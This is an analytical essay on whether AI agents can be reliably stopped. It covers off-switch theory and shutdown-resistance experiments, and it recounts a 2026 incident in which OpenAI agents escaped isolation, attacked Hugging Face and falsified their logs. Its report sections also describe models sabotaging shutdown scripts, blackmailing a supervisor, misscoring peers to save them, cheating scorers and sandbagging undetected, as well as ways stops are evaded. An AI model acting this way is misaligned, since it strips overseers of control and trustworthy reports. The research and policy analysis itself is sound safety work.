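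People would sometimes want a system not to accept being stopped. The paper imagines a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The danger is that an agent could wrongly judge its operators to be as unfit to stop it as the toddler is.

For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the general rule:

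Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option. E[π′] measures how closely the human's approval tracks the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when it is unsure and the human's judgement is informative, but not when it strongly favours one option and expects the human to overrule it.

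A designer might respond by making the robot very unsure, but that makes it less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also analysed only a single decision, in which the robot could learn only from the human's response. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility* had raised a similar worry about an agent told to maximise human satisfaction but unsure how. The agent would try to learn which drugs please people most, and would still resist when people tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

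Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines how much the result depends on its assumptions. In his example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will refuse in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. The bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. This half-point advantage disappears if the chance that Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences exceeds about 1.2%. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. If Rob were more confident that Alice would like the hotel, an even smaller chance of error would remove the advantage.

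Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer in that case, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. A system can therefore be willing to listen without being willing to stop.

One could object that an agent should sometimes ignore people who are mistaken. Neth accepts that Rob's choice is rational given its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. Designers made the agent uncertain about human preferences because they could not write those preferences down correctly, and there is no reason to think they would find it easier to give the agent correct starting beliefs about them.

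He also questions whether an agent would always value information about what people want. Agents that pay special attention to the worst case sometimes do better by avoiding information, because it may mislead them. So do some agents that work with ranges of probability instead of exact figures. The proof also assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability, which takes too much computation for any real system to follow exactly.

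*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit another assumption, that the human knows what the action is worth and only the robot is unsure. In practice, each usually knows things the other does not. For example, an agent may have read ten thousand files that its supervisor has never opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that an AI in this situation may avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and the two have exactly the same interests, and that some obvious remedies make the problem worse.

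### Thornley's three theorems

Both of these approaches design a particular agent and then look for faults. Thornley instead proved what follows for any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions. His first theorem has six, which concern how the agent ranks "lotteries", or sets of possible futures with a probability attached to each:

1. Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
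2. It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction in choosing now.
3. It cares about results and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them.
4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not mind moving probability from one to the other.
5. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
6. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A.

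Suppose the agent can raise or lower the chance that someone presses its button, and this choice affects nothing else. The theorem shows that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Only an agent with no preference either way can be relied on to leave the button alone.

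The second theorem shows how rare that is. It assumes the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run, in which it shuts down early, or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to the short run with 3. So each short run can tie with at most one long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the rest, it has a reason to influence the button.

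Interfering usually takes time and computing power, which might deter an agent. But a patient agent accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and in the third theorem Thornley proves that even a minimally patient agent will in some cases accept a loss now to influence its shutdown later. More patient agents will accept larger losses. This is a problem because an agent needs patience to do anything that takes more than a moment.

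The list of conditions is meant to help people look for a solution, since an agent that is sure to leave its button alone must break at least one of them. An agent that broke the second could not think one step ahead and would be useless. One that broke the sixth could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Developers could try to break the third by training the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong enough and covered every form of tampering. Armstrong's version of utility indifference breaks the first condition. According to Soares and colleagues, it avoids the problem of the neglected button but still makes the agent act as if it had incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. The remaining condition an agent could break is completeness.

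### An agent with no preference about when it stops

An agent violates completeness if it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone may be unable to rank jobs in two cities, and an extra ten dollars a year for one job would not settle the choice, as it would if the person were indifferent. Because a preferential gap remains after a small improvement to either option, the argument about short and long runs does not apply.

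In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent would prefer more facts to fewer when comparing two short runs or two long ones, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. It could therefore work well without having a reason to prolong the run.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues published tests of the idea in 2026. Thorstad describes their experiments in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can lengthen the game by stepping on a square that delays its shutdown. Training rewarded agents for choosing evenly between game lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible in the length they chose. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

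Thorstad objects that this training makes an agent less useful, because people often want an agent to take longer if it will do better. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent steps on a certain square. The trained agent picks each length about half the time, and it would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins, because it has no preference between lengths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

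The even split is also awkward for a stop mandate. It is evidence that the agent has no preference about how long it runs, but an agent that chose evenly when it could block its own shutdown without giving anything up would block it about half the time. The hope must be that blocking shutdown nearly always means giving something up, and that an agent with nothing to gain from a longer run will not do it. An experiment with coins in a grid is a long way from testing that in an agent that has a company's credentials and is halfway through a week's work.

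In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest instead making the agent want to be shut down. If such an agent escaped its makers' control, it would switch itself off, which would warn them that it had become able to escape. The objection, which *Corrigibility* raised against rewarding a stop too highly, is that the agent has a reason to manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

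### Ranking the stop above the task

The agent broke its stop button for a gain of 0.1 because it valued the button and its task on the same scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a game in which the human sends a shutdown instruction along with information about which action to take, and the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. "Non-Archimedean" utilities rank some goods absolutely above others, so that no amount of the lesser good makes up for a loss of the greater. An agent that ranked a working stop button above its task in this way would not break the button for any gain on the task.

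In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi divides an agent's objective into five parts and weights them so that deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth and limiting side effects all come before the task. He proves that the agent defers in a single round of the off-switch game even when it and the human have different information. For many rounds, and for agents that create other agents, he allows for imperfect training and proves a limit on the probability of a violation. To rely on these proofs, a developer would still have to show that training had installed the five parts as accurately as the proofs require. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever violate the safety conditions.

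Ranking the stop first has a drawback that Soares and colleagues noticed in 2015. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

### What the results do and do not predict

Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorems leave out the important effect a request can have on an agent's preferences. His dog would prefer to eat the disgusting things it picks up, but when he tells it to drop one, it prefers to obey and does. The first theorem is about an agent that nobody has asked to stop.

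He argues that a request to stop would change the agent's choice in two ways. It would be evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would distinguish between continuing and continuing against an order. Such an agent would break the third condition because it would care how it got its results.

The argument about evidence is close to the reasoning behind the off-switch game, so Neth's difficulty applies to it. A confident agent may conclude that the person asking it to stop is mistaken. Thorstad is mostly concerned with emphatic warnings of an existential catastrophe, which should shift an agent's beliefs considerably. But companies stop systems for many other reasons. The June order to Anthropic concerned its users' nationality, and would have given an agent almost no evidence about whether its task was harmful. A stop mandate has to cover orders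 like that too.

The argument about wishes assumes that training has made the agent care about them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls this the alignment problem restated. It argues that a system able to overcome its constraints would accept them only if it truly valued doing so. Otherwise, people would need an architecture that no amount of intelligence could get around, or a system too weak to try. The paper leaves open the possibility that a capable system might conclude on its own that it should accept correction because it needs people's trust.

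People also cite a result from Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) as a reason to expect resistance. In Thorstad's reconstruction, they consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training. Most of those reward functions favour carrying on, because there are many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down. Thorstad replies that learning does not work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake merely because they have never seen one. This is a good reply to the assumption of equal likelihood, but it helps less if the training contained few shutdown orders to generalise from. Thorstad agrees that including more of them would be sensible.

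"Not guaranteed" therefore has a fairly narrow meaning. Each theorem shows that an agent with certain preferences will interfere, or that an agent with certain others will defer, but none establishes which preferences a developer's training produces. A guarantee would need a proof whose conditions a real system demonstrably meets in all the circumstances it will encounter. Neth describes the obstacle as a dilemma in which strong assumptions allow interesting proofs about agents that may never exist, while weak assumptions cover the agents people might build but allow very little to be proved about them.

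The lack of a guarantee does not show that resistance is likely. Neth goes somewhat beyond his theorem when he says there is no good reason to think failures to defer would be extremely rare, since people often misstate what they want. He is right that the frequency matters less when one failure could do irreversible damage. But how often a person errs is different from how often an agent would override that person. The second frequency depends on the agent's confidence, which is an input to the mathematics.

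### Whether language models have such preferences

All of this assumes that an AI system has stable preferences. Neth grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. A chess program computes a score for each position, whereas a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and its developers then train it further to give answers that people approve of. If a language model has preferences about being stopped, they are patterns in its behaviour that may change with the wording of a request.

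A model whose choices are that erratic does not meet Thornley's conditions, so his theorems do not show whether it would resist being stopped. His conditions are sufficient for interference but not necessary. A model might get past a shutdown script because its training rewarded finishing tasks, even if it has no consistent ranking of futures.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, lists practical measures that can be used before the theory is settled. They include training a model directly to accept shutdown and correction, having it defer when uncertain, and restricting its capabilities to protect the oversight mechanisms. The survey also warns against confusing a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, with a submissive one, which obeys anyone. It describes how to design agents that accept legitimate correction but still refuse misuse as an unsolved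 problem.

Erratic preferences may also be temporary. Thornley's theorems apply to agents that make fine distinctions between outcomes and will accept a loss now for a gain later. He chose those properties because a useful agent needs them. An agent that runs a customer's project for a month, for example, needs both.

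## Checking whether present systems resist

The theorems do not show how today's language models behave when someone tries to stop them. Since 2025 researchers have tested this in staged computer environments, and in July 2026 OpenAI had to stop real agents that had broken out of a test.

People often use "resisting shutdown" for three different behaviours. A model may interfere with a shutdown because stopping would keep it from finishing a task. It may interfere because it acts as if its own survival matters, whatever the task. And an agent may do things nobody authorised, such as breaking into another company's computers, without opposing any attempt to stop it. This last behaviour is mainly a problem of detection, because a working stop switch only helps once somebody realises it is needed.

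### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiments. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer it was running on would shut down. A script that the model could alter would carry out the shutdown. The model could let the shutdown happen and leave some problems unsolved, or interfere and finish the set.

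o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. But nobody had told it to accept a shutdown. It had an instruction to solve the problems and a notice that something was about to interrupt it, and a person who postpones an automatic restart to finish an email behaves in much the same way.

The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models still sabotaged the script, all of them OpenAI reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in a long intermediate text before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included the instruction. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it. In July 2025, whether a model resisted depended a good deal on which company had trained it.

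Some readers objected that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Schlatter and colleagues therefore wrote four prompts that ranked the two orders. In the most emphatic, allowing the shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. The highest rate they singled out was for codex-mini, a programming model, which prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

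Small changes to the set-up had effects that the researchers could not always explain. Resistance rose when they moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer writes standing orders for a product. It should have fallen, because OpenAI trains its models to put developers' orders above users'. This complicates a stop mandate, because a company would naturally put an instruction to accept being stopped in the system prompt. Asking for more reasoning made no noticeable difference to most models, but it more than doubled the rate of sabotage in o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

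Schlatter and colleagues also looked for signs of a survival drive. When they told the models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, every model tested resisted shutdown substantially more. The researchers gave this result little weight because the story was implausible and the models had probably recognised it as fiction. When asked to explain the sabotage, the models often admitted it and said they had needed to complete the task. Sometimes a model claimed that the developer had ordered it to override the shutdown, when the developer had ordered the opposite. The researchers could not check these explanations against the models' reasoning, because OpenAI does not show it to customers. They concluded that models of that date posed no significant threat, because the models could not yet create and carry out long-term plans.

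### Google DeepMind's explanation

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the environment and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read. They argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model was confused about its instructions. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Gemini and, for the last three versions below, 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini.

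| What the model was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% | No comparable figure |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% | No comparable figure |
| Accepting the shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to do so | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% | 100% |
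| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next step triggered the shutdown, so the 7% in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. If the model tried to hand in its answers early or looked at the files first, they counted a failure, even if it would have complied a moment later. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

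Gemini's reasoning supported the researchers' explanation. In the runs where it had advance notice and still did not comply at once, its reasoning always included the need to find a way to complete the maths task, or at least to save the answers it already had. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, in 33% of the failed runs without advance notice and 89% of the smaller number with it.

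The last row of the table is the best evidence against a survival drive. A model with such a drive would have as much reason to resist after finishing its work as before, but all three models stopped every time once their work was done. The row above is weaker evidence because the instructions were so clear that they might have masked a mild preference for survival.

DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves, which suggests that phrasing matters a lot. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. They think the experiments reveal a risk of accidents, in which a model misreads what people want, and provide little evidence that models pursue their own agendas.

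A reader who commented on the Palisade post got a similar result in a different way. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding them for answers that a program checks and finds correct. The reader guessed that the models were behaving as if such a program were still grading them, and rewrote the prompt to describe the grading. Under the new prompt, the model would get points for the user's task unless it received a shutdown notice, after which it could get points only for the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. Adding a line like Palisade's warning about never running again raised the rate to no more than 2% in any model. The reader had adjusted the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini until it worked, so the results for those two models are less informative than o3's.

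### What remains in dispute

Palisade's researchers agree that a drive to complete tasks explains much of what they saw, and they deny ever claiming that the models had a general wish to survive. But they point out that clear instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They also argue that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any bad behaviour, whereas they found the resistance on roughly the second thing they tried. Their complaint is reasonable, because the DeepMind results show that three models comply under some instructions, but not that they comply under the instructions companies actually write.

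A second dispute, in the comments on the DeepMind post, is about what the behaviour means. One commenter argued that "ambiguous instructions" misses the interesting part, which is that the model worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal and gave up the idea only because it gave priority to explicit orders. Another commenter distinguished narrow reasoning, in which a model avoids a shutdown because it would interrupt the task at hand, from a learned tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. This commenter thought that narrow reasoning, together with a habit of following instructions, explained everything in the experiments. The first replied that the theory had always been about exactly this narrow reasoning, and that a model only has to think harder to see how widely it applies.

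The first commenter seems right about the theory. Russell's coffee-fetching robot keeps itself running only because it has coffee to fetch, not because it fears death. So if models get past a shutdown script "only" to finish their maths, that is what the shutdown problem would lead us to expect. It doesn't follow that present models are much like the agents in the theorems, since a maximiser with a fixed goal would not give way just because someone worded the order better.

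For a stop mandate, the cause of resistance matters mostly because it determines the remedy. If the cause is unclear instructions, a developer can do a lot by writing better ones and training models on shutdown orders. But the person who gives the order to stop is often not the developer. A nurse who needs to halt a hospital's agent did not write its system prompt and cannot know whether her order conflicts with it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that users and developers can hardly be sure their instructions cover every situation an agent may meet.

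### Thirteen models

Palisade's researchers published a larger study of thirteen models from several companies in 2026. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when the prompt did not ask them to accept a shutdown. When the user's message asked them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

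Thorstad thinks this supports the modest claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts it supports much more. He argues that the task involved no significant harm, that one study of one task is weak evidence for a general claim, and that most of the resistance came from a single model which researchers already regarded as unusually risky. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance. He also relies on the DeepMind experiments, where telling the models exactly how to accept the shutdown removed the problem.

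These are good points against the claim Thorstad is examining, which concerns existential catastrophe. They carry less weight in judging a stop law, because a law applies to individual models, not to the average of thirteen. If a company sells a model that gets past its shutdown script in two-thirds of runs, the better behavior of the other twelve does not help that company's customers. On the other hand, Palisade's test measured how models treat a switch within their reach. The script ran on a computer that the model could alter, and a careful company would not leave its only switch there.

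The results are also getting old. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and o3 some months earlier, and both companies have since released more capable models. The figures don't show whether those newer models resist more or less.

### Preserving oneself and preserving others

Anthropic's study of what it called agentic misalignment (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that a model may act to preserve itself. In the experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is shutdown resistance even though the model touched no switch, because a stop path includes the people who decide to use it.

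This behaviour is harder to explain as confusion about a maths test. But the emails gave the model both a reason to act and an unusually convenient means, and the two rarely appear together in a real inbox. According to Schlatter and colleagues, Anthropic found that models showed more self-preservation when their written reasoning stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. One would expect the reverse if the models were only acting out a story.

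Researchers at the University of California reported in 2026 that models also protect one another. In one scenario from their preprint, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a company asks a model to score the work of a second AI agent and write an evaluation report. The company shuts down any agent that scores below a threshold, and the second agent's true performance is below it. The researchers tested whether the evaluator would misrepresent the result. Wanting to finish the assigned task can't easily explain a false score, because a false score is a failure at that task.

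Fortune (2026) reported in April that the behaviour became more common when the models had information that other models existed. The researchers suggested that models may be copying the way people protect those they care about. They also considered a broader aversion to harming other agents, or something like "AI solidarity". These explanations are guesses, and they are not evidence that the models have feelings.

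Companies increasingly use models to monitor other models, because no human team could read everything that thousands of agents write. If a monitoring model slants its reports, people may stop a dangerous agent late or not at all, even if that agent did nothing to protect itself.

### How OpenAI found and stopped its agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a different kind of evidence, because the agents were not in a shutdown test and their actions had real victims. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research published their own inquiry, for which OpenAI gave them access to about 1,300 transcripts.

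The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that require an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents with impossible exercises tended to look for ways to cheat. The agents shared their findings on a message board that they had improvised inside OpenAI's software, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with its filters against hacking turned off for the test.

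OpenAI had an early chance to stop this behaviour on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the run and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. As with the escalator near Boston, staff could have stopped the run but did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before its agents reached Hugging Face.

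On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it failed. The next day OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so it took the server offline and revoked their credentials. OpenAI repaired the flaw, set up a clean server and resumed the tests on July 7. Within two days new agents had built another message board and found another way onto the internet. These agents belonged to a new run that nobody had tried to stop, so they were not defying a stop. But OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while an earlier board existed. The model may therefore have kept the habit even though wiping the server removed the messages.

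The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. At about 01:30 UTC the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the outside investigators ranked as the chief coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget at that point. This was the largest stop of the episode, and it was probably an accident, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack.

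Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and a few left a record of how they reacted. One considered replacing an expired credential, found that it lacked the necessary access and decided to wait. Another thought the service was overloaded and also waited. A third told the other agents that its credential no longer worked. None of the three seems to have understood that people were locking it out, so their reactions are weak evidence of how they would have responded to an order to stop.

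OpenAI itself stopped the agents a week later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security tool raised another alert, this time about agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure. By July 20 staff had connected the two cases and stopped the ExploitGym runs, 23 days after the June alert, 12 days after agents in the new run first reached the internet and 9 days after the attack began. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

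OpenAI took hours to stop the evaluation but nine days to find every version of the model in use, even though the model was unreleased and ran on the company's own computers. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model and the versions derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

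In its account of these measures, OpenAI mentions no agent that tried to prevent or delay them. The outside inquiry can't confirm that none did, because the period it covered ended on July 13. Wijk and colleagues did find evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that others could learn how to cheat, and several crashed or ended their runs in the process. Agents acting as recruiters pressed agents with little remaining budget to take part.

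At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the log of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries, always in small trials as far as the investigators could see. Agents that gave a reason said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found none that said they were trying to deceive people. But a person deciding whether to stop an agent would probably read the same log, so false entries could still mislead them.

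The incident is therefore mostly a case of acting beyond authority. Thierer's remark that the system did what it was directed to do is only partly right. OpenAI had directed the agents to hack, but only by exploiting one flaw in an assigned program. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined the attack, and they recognised that it was outside their task. The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, they were trying to get a passing score.

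The inquiry also faced the difficulty with AI monitors. Wijk and colleagues had six days and far more text than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. They found no instance of it lying, but could not rule that out.

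### What developers report about their 2026 models

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards it has in commercial use, and that Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, but it is weak evidence about shutdown, because a model can stay within its task and still interfere when someone interrupts it.

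OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, opens with seven findings, none of which is a rate of shutdown resistance. The closest is a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also now monitors all internal use of Astra models with tools, a change directly relevant to the failure of June 27. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

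How well that monitoring works depends on what the model reveals. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI stresses that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

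Anthropic's claims for its models are comparative too. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties" relative to the more capable Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. That summary does not establish whether Opus 5 would accept a shutdown in the middle of a task.

Some of the doubt comes from inside the companies. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes OpenAI admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already doing this on safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

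## Deciding whether a stop duty depends on the system's cooperation

If a model can underperform without its developer noticing, a company would be unwise to let a stop depend on the model's good behaviour, and often it doesn't have to. Suppose a company runs an agent on its own servers. One group of machines holds the model's weights and runs inference. On another machine, an ordinary program sends the model its task and a record of events so far, receives the model's next request, carries it out using whatever passwords the program has, and sends back the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends, and people can interrupt it at five points.

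| How people stop the agent | Does the system have to cooperate? | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it to halt | Yes | Everything, if the model ignores the message |
| End its process | No, if the order comes from a computer the agent does not control | Other processes the agent has started |
| Stop inference | No, if the agent cannot reach the controls of the inference servers | Ordinary programs the agent left running |
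| Revoke its access | No | Anything that uses a password the company doesn't know about |
| Cut the power | No | Anything on other machines |

Telling the agent to halt only adds a message to the model's input. The model may generate no more action requests, or it may generate another, which the program will carry out as usual. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* points out that an emergency button on a factory machine is part of the machine's surroundings and works without any response from the machine.

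Ending the process means ending the program that runs the cycle. Most operating systems can either send the program a signal, which it can act on or ignore, or remove it by force. Forced removal doesn't need the program's cooperation, but the order has to come from a computer that the agent doesn't control. In Palisade's experiments, it came from a computer that the agent did control. An agent with enough rights on a machine can also start a second process or schedule one for later, and ending the first doesn't stop the second.

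An agent that has taken over its own workspace usually doesn't control the servers that run its weights, so stopping inference is harder for it to block than stopping it from within the workspace. Without inference the model can't choose another action, but a script the agent has already started, such as one that sends ten thousand emails, can keep running. The same servers may also be running the model for thousands of other customers, in which case the company has to identify and block the agent's requests or cut everyone off.

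Revoking access doesn't require the agent's cooperation, because a bank or an email service refuses the agent's password. But the company has to know which passwords the agent holds, and it can't cancel a login that belongs to somebody else. OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to get into at least four outside services, according to Congressman Ted Lieu.

Cutting the power stops everything running on a machine, including any scripts, but the person who notices a problem may not be near the machine. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that a company using a vendor's AI cannot just unplug it, because the machines are no longer on the company's premises. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. If authorisations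 expired every few days, the chips would stop unless someone renewed the authorisations.

The stops that need the least cooperation from the system tend to disrupt the most other work. A stop message halts one agent, while cutting the power to a data centre halts the work of everyone who uses it. Operators therefore have a reason to try the message first and hesitate before using the other methods.

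### Twelve agents left over

Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents that use the same model on its own servers, roughly the number in OpenAI's July test. If the company tries to stop them all by ending their processes but reaches only 99% of them, twelve will still be running.

How bad this is depends on why the order missed the twelve agents. If it missed them because one server was absent from the company's inventory, they are probably still doing their tasks, and a stop at another level will probably catch them. If two kinds of stop each miss 1% of agents, independently of each other, together they miss one agent in 10,000. Out of 1,200 agents, the company should expect 0.12 to be left running, which usually means none.

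However, the two kinds of stop may fail together, because an agent that has hidden a process from its operators may also have hidden a password. The second stop would then miss the same twelve agents. If each agent can start one copy of itself an hour, the twelve will become 768 after six hours and more than 1,200 after seven.

Stopping inference for the whole model ends this, because the twelve and all their copies need the same servers. A company that doesn't know why some agents survived should probably do it, even though every other customer of the model would lose service. Here a legal duty to be able to stop inference works whether or not the agents are willing to stop.

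Now suppose thirty of the agents had rented servers from a cloud company and left ordinary programs running there. When the developer stops inference, all 1,200 agents stop choosing actions, but the thirty programs continue. Only the cloud company can end them, and it will want to know who is asking and why. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI disasters might unfold, describes this as the general difficulty with off switches. A dangerous process may involve several systems, cross organisational boundaries, or produce outputs that other people have already acted on, so switching off the original system may not stop it.

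In this case, the developer needs cooperation from other companies. The campaign group ControlAI warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to act. H.R. 9917 would not shorten that wait much, since its emergency orders would bind only the company whose system caused the incident. California's vetoed bill did better here because it put a separate duty on operators of large computing clusters. Perez similarly proposes a public emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level.

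The hardest case is one in which somebody else holds the weights, perhaps a customer who downloaded them lawfully or a thief. None of the developer's five stops works on that copy. The holder has the same five stops on their own machines, so a law can still work if it can reach the holder. As Adam Thierer points out in Reason, American law does not govern Chinese systems.

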